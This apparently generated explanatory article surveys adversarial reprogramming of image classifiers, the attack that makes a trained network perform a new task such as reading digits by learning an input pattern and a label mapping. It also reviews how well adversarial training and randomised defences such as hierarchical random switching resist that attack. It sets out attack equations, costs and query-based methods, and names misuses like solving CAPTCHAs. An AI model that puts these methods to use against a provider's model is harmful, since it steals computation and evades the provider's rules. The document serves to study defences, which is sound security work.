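# Defences against adversarial reprogramming of neural networks: what has been tried and how well it has held up

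## What is adversarial reprogramming, and what would a defence have to prevent?

Adversarial reprogramming is an attack that makes a trained machine-learning model perform a task it was not trained for. The attacker changes only the model's inputs and chooses how to interpret its outputs. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) first demonstrated the attack in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*. They got neural networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes to recognise handwritten digits, without altering the weights, which are the numbers a network learns in training.

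The model under attack is called the target model. Its developer trained it for the original task, and the attacker wants it to do a new one, the adversarial task. The attacker does this by finding an adversarial program, a single pattern that is inserted into every input of the new task. A defence has to make such patterns useless or impractical to find, while the model still does its original task well.

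### How a photograph classifier comes to read digits

The original task in the 2018 example comes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with labels such as "tench", "goldfish" and "ostrich". The adversarial task comes from MNIST, a collection of small images of the digits 0 to 9. An ImageNet network has no output that means "3", so the attacker first defines a label mapping, which matches the network's classes to classes of the new task. The matched classes don't need to be related. Elsayed and colleagues used the first ten ImageNet classes in order, so tench stands for 0, goldfish for 1, and so on up to ostrich for 9.

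The attacker then puts the digit in the middle of a larger image and fills the border around it with a pattern of coloured pixels. That border is the adversarial program, and it is the same for every digit. In symbols, the program P and the finished image X are

P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

X = X̃ + P

W is an array of adjustable numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. M is a mask of the same shape, with 0 where the digit sits and 1 everywhere else. The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, which here sets the program to zero where the digit sits. The function tanh keeps every result between −1 and 1, the range of pixel values the network takes. X̃ is the digit in the middle of an otherwise blank image. Elsayed and colleagues used the mask to make the pictures easier to interpret, but the attack works without it.

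An image of 299 by 299 pixels has 89,401 positions. The 28 by 28 digit takes up 784 of them, less than one per cent. The other 88,617 form the border, which holds the program. With three colour channels, the attacker can set 265,851 values there freely.

To find good values, the attacker needs a set of digits with known labels. For a digit with label y, let h(y) be the ImageNet class (or classes) that the label mapping assigns to it, and let Pr(h(y) | X) be the probability that the network gives to h(y) for the image X. The attacker looks for the W that makes the following loss as small as possible over the training digits:

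−log Pr(h(y) | X) + λ‖W‖²

The first term is small when the network gives "tench" a high probability for every 0, "goldfish" for every 1, and so on for the other digits. The second term is λ times the sum of the squared entries of W, and it discourages a program that merely fits the quirks of the training digits. The attacker minimises the loss by gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, but adjusts the border pixels and keeps the network's weights fixed. At each step, the attacker computes how the loss would change if each border value rose a little, then moves every value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

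For Inception V3, one of the networks reprogrammed in 2018, the search for a program ran for 60,000 steps with 400 digits at each step, or 24 million passes of a digit through the network. Using the finished program takes the attacker almost no computation, because the target model does the rest. The attacker adds P to a new digit, submits the image and looks up the answer in the label mapping.

The label mapping can be more elaborate than a list of ten pairs. In *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) turned an ImageNet network into a classifier of skin lesions by averaging its scores for six classes, from tench to electric ray, and using the average as the score for one diagnosis. An experiment by Ye, Chen and Liu (2026), in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, shows how much the mapping matters. They used a small network that recognises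 upright digits, and returns only its predicted digit, to classify digits rotated by 90 degrees as odd or even. The error was 39.8% with an unrestricted label mapping but no change to the input, 36.1% with a choice of four rotations but a restricted mapping, and 1% with the choice of rotations and an unrestricted mapping. A model's provider can inspect the incoming images but not the mapping, which the attacker applies to the model's outputs.

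### What the first experiments found

Elsayed and colleagues attacked six networks and gave each three new tasks: reading MNIST digits, counting from one to ten white squares in a small image, and sorting the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The table shows each network's accuracy on test images, in per cent, next to its accuracy on its original task. The last column shows accuracy on MNIST digits with scrambled pixels.

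| Network | ImageNet (original task) | Counting squares | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Scrambled MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 78.0 | 99.93 | 97.5 | 69.1 | 97.1 |
| Inception V4 | 80.2 | 99.99 | 96.5 | 66.8 | 97.2 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 80.4 | 99.94 | 97.4 | 67.2 | 96.8 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 77.8 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 62.1 | 96.9 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 77.0 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 63.0 | 96.8 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 75.6 | 99.7 | 95.0 | 58.6 | 97.2 |

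Scrambling the digits tested whether reprogramming depends on the edges and strokes that digits and photographs share. The attack still worked when the digits no longer looked like images of anything, so a provider cannot assume a model is safe merely because its original task looks nothing like any task worth stealing. The CIFAR-10 results are more modest. Elsayed and colleagues' own comparison puts them close to what a plain fully connected network (one of the simplest designs) achieves on the same pictures.

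These numbers are old and come mostly from easy tasks. In *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reprogrammed a vision transformer, a newer type of network, to classify ten collections of images, with full access to its weights. Accuracy averaged 56.8%, but it was 96.7% on satellite photographs, 83.3% on house numbers and only 6.2% on makes of car. MNIST is close to the best case for the attacker, so a defence that holds there has passed a fairly hard test. Reprogramming mostly fails on the cars even without a defence, so a useless defence tested on them would look almost perfect.

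### Why a linear model escapes

Reprogramming depends on the target model being nonlinear, and Elsayed and colleagues show why in a few lines. Suppose that a model simply multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Split its input into the digit x̃ and the program θ, and split the weights to match, into v₁ for the digit and v₂ for the program. The output is then

v₁·x̃ + v₂·θ

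The second term is the same number for every digit because the program never changes. It can push the model towards one class or away from another, but it does so equally for a 3 and for an 8. The weights v₁, which determine how the model responds to the digit, stay as training left them, so the attacker cannot make the model respond to new features of the digit.

In a deep network, the adversarial program and the data interact. A typical unit outputs zero when its total input is below some threshold and passes the input on when it is above. The program contributes to that total, so it can determine which digits switch the unit on. Through thousands of units, it can change which features of the digit count towards the answer. Misclassification attacks, by contrast, work fairly well with a linear approximation of the network. The weakness that reprogramming exploits is therefore the interaction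 between program and data. A linear classifier would remove that interaction, but this is not a practical defence because nobody offers a linear image classifier that would be worth attacking.

### How it differs from making a model err

Most research on attacks of this kind concerns misclassification, where the attacker changes an input slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer on its original task. One example in the 2018 paper is a sticker that makes a self-driving car react to a phantom stop sign. The attacker usually computes a separate change for each image and keeps it small so that the image still looks normal to people. In reprogramming, the attacker computes one change for all images and doesn't need to keep it small, since often nobody looks at the input. Nearly invisible changes also work, but with lower accuracy.

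By 2018, other researchers had already applied one change to many inputs. Their "adversarial patch" led many models to answer "toaster" when it was placed in view of a camera. The patch produces the same answer every time, but a program has to produce the correct answer for each new digit, which the attacker does not know in advance.

This makes the defender's task easier in some ways and harder in another. A defence against misclassification has to recover the right label of a disturbed photograph, but a digit in a coloured frame has no right label among the ImageNet classes, so the network can give any answer that the attacker can't use. An occasional success for the attacker also does little damage, because a digit reader is only useful if it is right most of the time. The task is harder because many defences against misclassification assume that the attacker's change is small, and a border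 of 265,851 freely chosen values is a large change.

### Who would do this, and to what end

Elsayed and colleagues name the theft of computing power as the most direct harm. In their example, an attacker uses a cloud photo service's image classifier to solve CAPTCHAs, the small puzzles that keep automated programs from opening accounts, and create spam accounts. They consider it a greater danger that someone might use a provider's model for work the provider's rules forbid, and they mention that assistants could be turned into spies or spam bots. All of these harms were speculative. The experiments used publicly available networks and did not attack any live service.

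Stealing computation now looks like a weaker reason to reprogram a model than it did then, at least for image classification. Zhang and colleagues tested reprogramming on paid services, using satellite photographs in ten classes. On Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, two established methods that reprogram a model through queries alone cost $48 and $67 and reached 68.1% and 72.1% accuracy. On GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, the same methods cost $72 and $101 and reached 59.1% and 60.1%, compared with 59.4% without reprogramming. The researchers' own method sends each training image to the service once, uses the answers to prepare a free model on a local computer, and reprograms that model instead. It reached 87.2% for 30 cents. Somebody who only wants cheap computation therefore has little reason to reprogram a paid service. But this is one collection of images,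 and the comparison doesn't cover models with abilities that no free model has. For those models, use against the provider's rules remains a concern.

What an attacker can do depends on their access to the target model. A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and weights and can compute exact gradients, as in 2018. This is realistic for models that anyone can download, but the attacker then runs the model at their own expense and the provider cannot intervene. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the outputs, and has to estimate the gradients from many queries. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026), a paper about a different black-box attack, still describes reprogramming as typically needing white-box access or queries with gradients. Zheng and colleagues (2022) treat the pure black-box case as normal for online services. They also consider an attacker who prepares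 the program on a surrogate model that they control, then refines it with a few queries to the target.

The output a service returns also affects which attacks are possible. Some services return a score for every class, and others return only the winning label. *You Only Reprogram Once* (2026) describes a method that adjusts only the label mapping, not the program. It needs one pass over the data and no access to the weights, but it requires the full list of scores. Withholding the scores might therefore hinder such a method, while defences that break up the pixel pattern would not obviously affect it.

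Finally, an adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack around it. Defences of every kind tend to look better before such an attacker has tested them, so a result against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence gives only an upper limit on how well the defence works.

### The same technique in honest use

Most published work on the technique today uses it harmlessly, under the name model reprogramming, to adapt a trained model to a new task without retraining it. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, already discussed this use alongside the abuse. Reprogramming can outperform retraining when examples are scarce, and they conjecture that this is because a program has far fewer values to fit than a network has weights. The model also keeps its original function. Ye and colleagues list successes with images,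 text, time series and protein sequences. *Reprogramming Vision-Language Models via Structured Prompt Reparameterization* (2026) applies the idea to CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. A survey, *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (2025), groups reprogramming with prompt tuning and prompt instruction, two ways of steering a model through the text or other context that goes into it.

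Security researchers also use reprogramming as a tool. *REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses it against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training and later sets off with a trigger in the input. The owner of a suspect model trains a transformation that heavily alters every input, and reassigns the output classes to match, so that ordinary images still get the right answer but the trigger no longer works. In *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming*, Wen, Wang and Huang (2026) protect graph neural networks, which process data made of linked nodes, against people who copy a model by collecting its answers. They add learned disturbances that grow stronger when a query looks unlike the training data, and report that the copies lose up to 17% in accuracy compared with earlier defences. Reprogramming can also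 help attackers breach privacy. In *Repromia*, Huang, Wang and Wang (2026) learn an input pattern that exaggerates the difference between a model's responses to its training data and to other data. On language models, this raised the share of training records they could identify at a 1% false-alarm rate by an average of 10.68% over the next best method.

A provider who blocks every form of reprogramming also blocks customers who adapt its model to their own images for legitimate purposes. Attackers also don't need to improve their methods themselves, because researchers with legitimate aims publish better ones every few months.

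### How to judge a defence

*Everyone's a little bit racist* states that "input sanitization disrupts reprogramming", meaning that cleaning inputs before the model processes them helps. Judging such a claim requires three quantities.

Reprogramming accuracy is the reprogrammed model's accuracy on the adversarial task, which a defence is meant to lower. It has to be compared with the accuracy the same attack achieves on the undefended model, and with chance, which is about 10% for ten equally common classes. Even a large fall, from 97% to 60%, may not be enough, because a program that solves CAPTCHAs can try again when it fails.

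Clean accuracy is the defended model's accuracy on ordinary inputs for its original task. The attack never lowers it. Inception V3 classifies 78% of ImageNet photographs correctly whether or not someone has made an adversarial program for it. Any loss comes from the defence and affects honest users. The first figure is meaningless without this one, because even a model that answers at random is safe from reprogramming.

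To build a working program, an attacker needs labelled examples, computing time, queries, money and, where the service blocks suspicious users, new accounts. Zhang and colleagues counted 613 million and 754 million queries for the two query-based methods when adapting CLIP to ten collections of images, compared with 0.12 million to classify the test images without adaptation. A defence can therefore succeed by making reprogramming take more resources than the result is worth to the attacker, even if the model is no harder to reprogram in principle. For the satellite photographs, a free local model and 30 cents of queries did better than either method, so reprogramming was already not worthwhile even with no defence in place.

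## Does adversarial training stop reprogramming?

Adversarial training is one of the most common defences against misclassification attacks. At each training step, the developer alters the training images so that the current model tends to misclassify them, then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies them correctly. Elsayed and colleagues tried this against reprogramming in 2018 and found that it made almost no difference to the attacker. Later experiments with other networks and harder tasks suggest that it does help.

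### How the training works

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Visual Prompting*, write adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

minimise over w: the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, w, y) ]

Here x is a training image, y its correct label, w the network's weights and L the loss. The disturbance δ belongs to Δ, the set of changes no larger than a limit ε. Developers often measure size by the largest change to any single pixel value. The inner part finds the allowed disturbance that raises the loss most, and the outer part finds the weights that keep the loss lowest under that disturbance.

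Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the input gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Multi-step methods take many smaller steps and trim the total change to at most ε after each one. They find more damaging disturbances, so training with them usually gives a stronger defence but takes longer.

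Adversarial training may also help somewhat against reprogramming, because a program works by changing input values to change a loss, and adversarial training makes the loss less sensitive to such changes, at least near the training images. Zheng and colleagues (2021) approximate the loss as a linear function of the input. Under that approximation, a program whose values cannot exceed ε lowers the loss by at most ε times the summed absolute values of the average input gradient, so smaller gradients would mean a weaker program. But none of the networks in their experiments were adversarially trained.

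*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) notes that adversarially trained models also typically have better-behaved gradients. This might make it easier for an attacker to search for a program by following gradients.

### The 2018 test

Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed an adversarially trained Inception V3 to read MNIST digits. It classified 97.52% of the test digits correctly, against 97.53% for the ordinary Inception V3, a difference of one image in the 10,000-image test set. They concluded that standard defences have "little efficacy against adversarial reprogramming".

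The two attacks used different settings. For the adversarially trained network, the search ran for 100,000 steps with 300 digits at each, or 30 million passes through the network, compared with 24 million for the ordinary one. It also used a weaker penalty on large program values. The defended network may therefore have taken more work to reprogram, but the paper reports no run with equal settings to settle this. In *AI Product Security*, a primer for developers, Ericsson employees Isaac and Reno (2023) likewise suggest that adversarial training leaves the weakness in place but might increase the computation an attack needs. They report no experiment. Even if the defence caused the whole difference, 25% more computation, needed only once, would deter very few attackers.

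This is also narrow evidence about standard defences in general. It covers one network and one task, and the task is too easy to reveal much. A ResNet V2 50 with random weights could be reprogrammed to classify 93.3% of the digits correctly, although the other five untrained networks reached only 10% to 45%. Elsayed and colleagues did not test the adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a harder task on which a defence could have made more difference.

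A network trained on multi-step attacks would have been a more demanding test. The network used came from Tramèr and colleagues (2017), whose method adds single-step attacks to the training data, some of them computed on other networks. This training lowered its clean accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, which is little for a defence of this kind.

### Harder tasks on robust networks

The later evidence comes from researchers who reprogram networks for legitimate purposes, which they call visual prompting. *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models* (2022) describes adversarial reprogramming as serving essentially the same purpose as prompting. Li and colleagues studied how well visual prompting works on adversarially trained ("robust") networks. Their measurements can also serve as a test of adversarial training as a defence, though that was not their aim.

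They learned prompts for eight image datasets on four robust networks trained on ImageNet, and for three of those datasets on ordinary networks too. They used two label mappings: a random one, which pairs old and new classes before training and stays fixed, and an iterative one, which pairs them again after each round of training according to the network's predictions for the new images.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18, a small image classifier, with the iterative mapping. The last column gives accuracy with the addition of Li and colleagues' remedy, described below.

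| New task | Ordinary network | Robust network | Robust network with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 52.9 | 17.5 | 20.2 |
| Flowers | 29.0 | 18.9 | 22.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 25.1 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Satellite photographs | 85.2 | 59.2 | 61.8 |
| House numbers | 75.2 | 34.5 | 35.4 |
| Pets | 65.4 | 16.6 | 23.0 |
| Textures | 35.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| Makes of car | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

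The figures for an ordinary ResNet-18 in the last five rows come from *You Only Reprogram Once*, which lists earlier results with the same kind of mapping. Comparing across papers is risky, but the figures for the three tasks that appear in both papers differ by less than 1.2 points.

Li and colleagues ran 18 comparisons themselves, covering three tasks, three networks and two mappings. The robust network was less accurate than the ordinary one in all of them, by between about a third and about seven eighths of the ordinary network's accuracy. On the flowers task with the iterative mapping, the ordinary version of a small vision transformer reached 77.5% accuracy and the robust version reached 14.3%.

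Reading house numbers is also a digit-reading task, close to the CAPTCHA example of 2018, and accuracy on it fell from about 75% to 34%. That is a much larger drop than the loss of a single MNIST digit. House numbers are harder to read than MNIST digits, and the two studies also used different networks and different adversarial training, so they don't show which of these differences matters most.

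The researchers also didn't compare pairs of networks that differ only in adversarial training. In an earlier version of the study, *Towards Robust and Accurate Visual Prompting* (2023), Li, Li and colleagues explained that the robust ResNets all came from one 2020 paper and the ordinary networks from two public software libraries. Other differences in training could explain part of the gap, perhaps especially the very large gap for the vision transformer. More robust networks don't reliably resist prompting better, either. With three different robust networks, Li and colleagues found no clear relationship between how the networks differed on ImageNet and how their prompts differed on new tasks.

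Their pictures of the prompts suggest a possible cause. Prompts for ordinary networks look like noise, while prompts for robust networks contain recognisable shapes and textures. An ordinary network probably responds to many faint patterns that mean nothing to people, all of which a prompt can use. Adversarial training teaches the network to ignore such patterns, which would leave the attacker with fewer ways to steer it. Li and colleagues instead attribute this to the more complex boundaries that a robust network draws between its classes, which a prompt cannot move.

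### Why did it fail in 2018?

Elsayed and colleagues suggested three reasons for their result but didn't test them separately. One was that reprogramming has a different goal from the attacks used in training. *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) similarly contrasts attacks, which aim to cause wrong predictions, with prompts, which lower the network's loss. But an attack designed to make a stop sign pass for a speed-limit sign also lowers a loss, the one for the attacker's chosen class. The real difference is that adversarial training doesn't include a single pattern that has to produce many different answers. Li and colleagues' prompts had to do this too, and they worked much less well on robust networks, so the difference in goal can't by itself make adversarial training useless.

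A second suggestion was that programs can be far larger than ε, the largest change that adversarial training prepares a network for. This plausibly explains the MNIST result. A simple test would be to shrink the permitted program step by step on both versions of Inception V3 and see whether the adversarially trained one begins to resist as the limit approaches ε. Elsayed and colleagues restricted the program's size only on the ordinary network. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues' formulation sets no limit on the prompt, and robust networks still resisted it. Even a program larger than ε has to use the features that adversarial training left in the network.

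They also suspected that the protection might not extend from the original data to digits. Li and colleagues ran a fairly direct test of this, using FGSM to attack images that a prompted network had classified correctly. The robust ResNet-18 with the iterative mapping still correctly classified 69.0% of the traffic signs, 40.7% of the flowers and 32.8% of the pets. Prompts on an ordinary network showed no such robustness. These results suggest that at least some of the protection carries over to new data.

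The robustness that carries over doesn't help the provider, because it protects the attacker's new classifier against small disturbances but doesn't stop the attacker from building it. The percentages also overstate how robust the network is, since they leave out every image it got wrong before the attack. It classified only 17.5% of the traffic signs correctly before the attack, so about 12% of all signs were still classified correctly afterwards. FGSM takes a single step, so a multi-step attack would probably have caused more errors.

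### Can the attacker win back the lost accuracy?

Li and colleagues wanted reprogramming to work, so they tried to recover the accuracy it loses on robust networks. Their method, prompt boundary loosening, merges the network's 1,000 outputs into groups and represents each group by its highest score. The label mapping then pairs new classes with groups instead of single outputs, so the prompt can succeed by raising any output in the right group. On traffic signs, this recovered 2.8 of the 35.4 points that separate the robust ResNet-18 from the ordinary one. Across three tasks and three networks with the iterative mapping, it recovered less than a tenth of the gap in seven of nine cases. The exceptions were flower classification on the two ResNets, where it recovered 39% and 56%.

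The choice of label mapping can make a bigger difference. On a robust ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, accuracy on pets rose from 3.6% with the random mapping to 27.2% with the iterative one. Both mappings tie each new class to a single output and ignore most of the others.

*You Only Reprogram Once* uses all 1,000 of the network's output scores. For each new class, the method averages each score over the labelled examples. It also measures how the scores vary together within classes, and uses these two quantities to calculate how much each score should count for or against each new class. On an ordinary ResNet-18, with every method receiving images in the same form, average accuracy over twelve tasks was 43.2% with the iterative mapping and a fully trained program, 60.8% with a linear mapping trained along with the program, and 69.1% with the new mapping and no training of the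 program.

That study used only networks with ordinary training, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement would carry over to robust ones. If a robust network's scores still contain the information that separates traffic signs or pets, the low figures in the table mostly reflect a poor mapping, and an attacker who sees all the scores could do much better. If adversarial training has removed that information, the low figures reflect a real effect of the training. Running the new mapping on the robust networks would show which explanation is right.

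House numbers may be an exception. On the ordinary network, the new mapping alone reached 60.6%, below the 78.3% of the iterative mapping with a trained program. It reached 84.7% only after 20 rounds of training the program. For images this unlike ordinary photographs, the attacker seems to need a good program as well as a good mapping, and programs are harder to write for robust networks.

Adversarial training to guard against misclassification probably also gives a model some resistance to reprogramming, but that benefit alone would be hard to justify given the loss of clean accuracy. In the one direct test, adversarial training gave no protection on an easy task, and a robust ResNet-18 still sorted satellite photographs into ten classes with 59% accuracy. Nobody in these studies attacked a robust network with the best mapping now available.

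## How do randomised networks resist reprogramming, and what did the tests show?

Adversarial training produces a network that is harder to manipulate but stays the same from one run to the next, so an attacker can take as long as necessary to find its weaknesses. A stochastic defence makes part of the network random each time it runs, so the attacker needs a program that works on whichever version of the network processes the digit. In 2019, Xiao Wang and six co-authors tried several stochastic defences against reprogramming and reported that their own, hierarchical random switching (HRS), worked best. Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they knew of no other proposed defence against this attack.

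### One program for many networks

Wang's doctoral thesis, *Topics of deep learning in security and compression* (2021), starts from two observations about misclassification attacks. Changing every pixel of an image by a small random amount barely affects a network's output, but moving the image in a direction that an attack has found clearly raises the score of the attacker's chosen class. Successful attacks therefore depend on rare weak spots. Wang also trained several networks with the same design and procedure but different random starting weights. They were about equally accurate and equally easy to attack, but the weak spots around the same image lay in different directions for each network.

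If a network switches at random among such versions, an attack has to work on all of them, as co-author Pin-Yu Chen explains in TechTalks' *How randomness can protect neural networks against adversarial attacks*. For reprogramming, this changes the attacker's problem to

minimise over W: the average over digits (x, y) and random draws r of [ −log Pr_r(h(y) | X) ]

As before, W holds the adjustable values of the program, X is the finished image and h(y) is the class that stands for the digit's label. Each r is one random draw, and Pr_r is the probability given by the network from that draw. The lowest loss the attacker can reach with one program is at least as high as the average they could reach with a separate program for each draw. The gap depends on how much the networks differ. If the draws produce nearly identical networks, a single program will suit them all.

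Randomness could matter more for reprogramming than for misclassification, because a program that reads digits correctly on only a few of the random draws is of little use.

Randomness also disturbs the attacker's search, because the input gradient from one draw may point in an unhelpful direction for the next. This probably hinders reprogramming less than misclassification, because many of the random errors would cancel out over a longer search. The public code for the defence, *Hierarchical Random Switching* (Wang, 2019), defaults to 100 steps per image for misclassification attacks, while the 2018 search for a program on Inception V3 took 60,000 steps.

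Developers benefit from the same effect when they train a random network. *Block Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a simpler relative of HRS in which the upper layers of a network learn while the layers beneath them switch at random. The upper layers needed only one pass through the MNIST training data and five through CIFAR-10. The researchers attribute this to the gradients for the weights, which they say are not random, unlike those for the input. But the gradients for the upper layers depend on which layers are active beneath them, and the upper layers still learned. An attacker's program could learn in the same way, so most of the protection would have to come from real differences between the versions of the network.

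### Three defences that add noise

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) sets the outputs of some randomly chosen units to zero on each run and scales up the rest to compensate. Units with small outputs are more likely to be zeroed, and Wang and colleagues note that this limits the harm to accuracy. A developer can add SAP to a trained network without retraining it.

Dropout is a common training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that units don't rely too heavily on one another. Developers normally turn it off when training ends, but defensive dropout keeps it on, at a rate that can differ from the one used in training. If r′ is the share of units switched off in use, the defence multiplies the remaining units' outputs by 1/(1 − r′) to keep the layer's average output the same. At a rate of 0.7, three units in ten remain and their outputs are multiplied by about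 3.3.

The third defence adds Gaussian noise, random numbers drawn from a bell curve, to the input of every convolutional layer (a layer that slides small filters across the image). It does this during both training and use, and developers can set the strength of the noise separately for the first convolutional layer and for the others.

These methods produce an enormous number of versions of a network. For example, a layer of 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible dropout patterns. But each version is a disturbed copy of a network with one set of weights, so a program that works on the undisturbed network has a good chance of working on many of the copies. HRS has far fewer versions but is designed to make them differ more.

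### How HRS works

HRS divides an ordinary network, called the base network, into blocks of consecutive layers. It replaces each block with several parallel channels that have the same structure as the original block but different weights. On each run, a switcher randomly picks one channel in every block, and the chosen channels form the active path that processes the input.

Wang's experiments used a small image classifier as the base network. It had four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. By default, Wang's code puts the convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer in the first block, and the last fully connected layer in the second. If each block has 30 channels, one image might pass through channel 7 of the first block and channel 22 of the second, and the next image through channels 19 and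 4. The active path has the same structure as the base network, so one run takes about as much computation as running the base network.

A developer can't cut 30 separately trained networks in half and mix the halves, because each upper half learns to process the output of its own lower half, and another network's lower half will encode the same image differently. HRS solves this problem by training the networks from the bottom up.

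For the first block, the developer trains a complete network from random starting weights and keeps only its lower part as a channel. Repeating this 30 times with new starting weights gives 30 different channels, whose weights the developer then freezes. For the second block, the developer puts a new upper part with random weights on top of the first block and trains it while the switcher keeps changing the channel underneath, so the upper part has to learn to work with all 30 lower channels. The developer repeats this until the second block also has 30 channels. The developer adds any further blocks in the same way, training each one while the frozen blocks below it keep switching channels.

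Any of the 30 lower channels can connect to any of the 30 upper ones, so 60 trained channels give 30 × 30 = 900 paths. By default, Wang's code allows 40 epochs, or passes through the training data, for each channel. Training all 60 takes 2,400 epochs at that setting, compared with 40 for a single network. The defended network also holds 30 copies of every layer, so its weights need about 30 times as much memory. In TechTalks, Chen responds to the concern about memory by saying that adversarial training also calls for larger networks. A thirtyfold increase is still very hard to accept for a large model, though it is easy for a small classifier.

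Wang calls this form of randomness decentralised. With dropout or Gaussian noise, every version derives from the same base network, so an attacker can turn off the randomness, prepare an attack on the base network and use it on the random versions. HRS has no base network. An attacker who fixes one path gets a working network, but it is only one of 900 and has no special relation to the others.

The 900 paths are less varied than they might seem, however, because each lower channel is shared by 30 of them. The adversarial program first passes through one of only 30 lower channels, where most of the conversion from pixels to features happens. An attacker who can get all 30 to produce suitable features may have little left to do in the second block.

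### How much do the versions differ?

Wang measured how much the input gradient varies from run to run, using misclassification attacks on CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows the gradient's average standard deviation next to the percentage of attacks that failed. The percentages are averages over several attack strengths. The attacker used projected gradient descent, a multi-step method, and took no special measures against the networks' randomness. The numbers after HRS are the channel counts for the two blocks.

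| Network | Spread of the input gradient | Attacks that failed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 29.2 |
| SAP | 0.034 | 29.4 |
| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 0.114 | 29.6 |
| Dropout, rate 0.3 | 0.230 | 29.6 |
| Dropout, rate 0.7 | 0.519 | 32.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.641 | 39.9 |
| HRS, 10 × 10 | 0.738 | 61.0 |
| HRS, 20 × 20 | 0.789 | 66.7 |
| HRS, 30 × 30 | 0.798 | 69.7 |

Wang concludes that a wider spread goes with a stronger defence. The order of the rows fits this, but the relation is far from proportional. Dropout at a rate of 0.7 has about 15 times the spread of SAP but stops only 3 percentage points more of the attacks. The smallest HRS network has a spread only 15% larger than Gaussian noise, but it improves on the undefended network by about three times as much.

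The shape of the gradient distribution may explain part of this. In Wang's example for a single input value, the gradients for SAP, dropout and Gaussian noise cluster around one value, while those for HRS do so less clearly. Wang and colleagues found several separate clusters for Block Switching. An attacker can usually move in a useful direction by following the centre of a single cluster, but the average of several clusters may not suit any version of the network well.

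Adding more paths has diminishing returns. Going from 100 paths to 900 raised the share of failed attacks by less than 9 percentage points. Block Switching, which has only one switching block, also levelled off. A strong misclassification attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded every time on the ordinary network, 22.2% of the time with five channels and 12.1% with nine. Most of the improvement came from the first four channels. A few quite different networks seem to provide much of the benefit, at least against misclassification.

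Defensive dropout had performed much better in another of Wang's experiments, cutting the success rate of a misclassification attack from 100% to about 43%. That attack searches for a very small change that still fools the network. Such a change often succeeds by a narrow margin, so even mild randomness can spoil it. Projected gradient descent allows changes up to a fixed size, so it can produce changes that succeed by a larger margin. Reprogramming is closer to projected gradient descent, because the attacker has no reason to keep the program small. Results against the smallest possible changes therefore probably overstate how well a noise-based defence works against reprogramming.

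### The reprogramming test

Wang's thesis repeats the 2019 test, in which the target model was the small CIFAR-10 classifier and the adversarial task was reading MNIST digits. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels and MNIST digits are 28 by 28, so a border around a full-size digit would be only two pixels wide. That border would contain 240 pixels, or 720 colour values, compared with 265,851 in the ImageNet experiment. A frame like the one used in 2018 would therefore probably have worked poorly as an adversarial program.

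The researchers instead changed the digit with a locally connected layer. This layer computes each value of the new image as a weighted sum of a small patch of the digit, with different weights at every position. The kernel size is the size of the patch, so each new value depends on four pixels with a 2×2 kernel and nine with a 3×3 kernel. If the layer computes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image from a grey digit, it has 12,288 weights with the smaller kernel and 27,648 with the larger one, not counting any constants it adds. The attacker trains these weights by gradient descent and leaves the target model unchanged. The researchers mapped the labels in order, with the first CIFAR-10 class standing for 0, the second for 1, and so on.

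This is a broader attack than adding the same pattern to every digit. A fixed pattern cannot reprogram a linear model, but a locally connected layer can. If the layer multiplies the digit x by a table of weights A, and the linear model then applies its own weights v, the output is

v·(Ax) = (Aᵀv)·x

where Aᵀ is the table A with its rows and columns exchanged. The model's weights v stay fixed, but the weights that act on the digit are now Aᵀv, and the attacker can change them by choosing A. The defences in this test therefore faced an attacker with more freedom than Elsayed and colleagues had in 2018. On the other hand, the attacker's own layer may have done part of the digit reading, so the results may not carry over exactly to a program that is a fixed pattern.

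Without a defence, reprogramming accuracy reached up to 90.53% with the 2×2 kernel and 95.07% with the 3×3 kernel after several epochs of training. Wang then compared the stochastic defences while training the input layer for 50 epochs, and found that HRS "can significantly reduce" reprogramming accuracy and that the other defences were less effective.

Wang presents this comparison as curves on a graph, and neither the text nor the notes accompanying the code give reprogramming accuracy figures for any defended network. The ranking of the defences is therefore clearer than the size of the benefit. The size matters because a fall from 95% to 15% would leave the attacker with little more than guesses, while a fall to 70% would still leave a network that reads most digits correctly.

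### How hard did the attacker try?

The choice of MNIST favoured the attacker, but the attack was trained only briefly. MNIST has 60,000 training digits, so 50 epochs over all of them come to 3 million passes through the network, an eighth of the 24 million that Elsayed and colleagues used for Inception V3. A program that has to suit many paths may need longer training. Because the test stopped at a fixed number of epochs, it can't fully show whether the defence blocks reprogramming or only slows it down.

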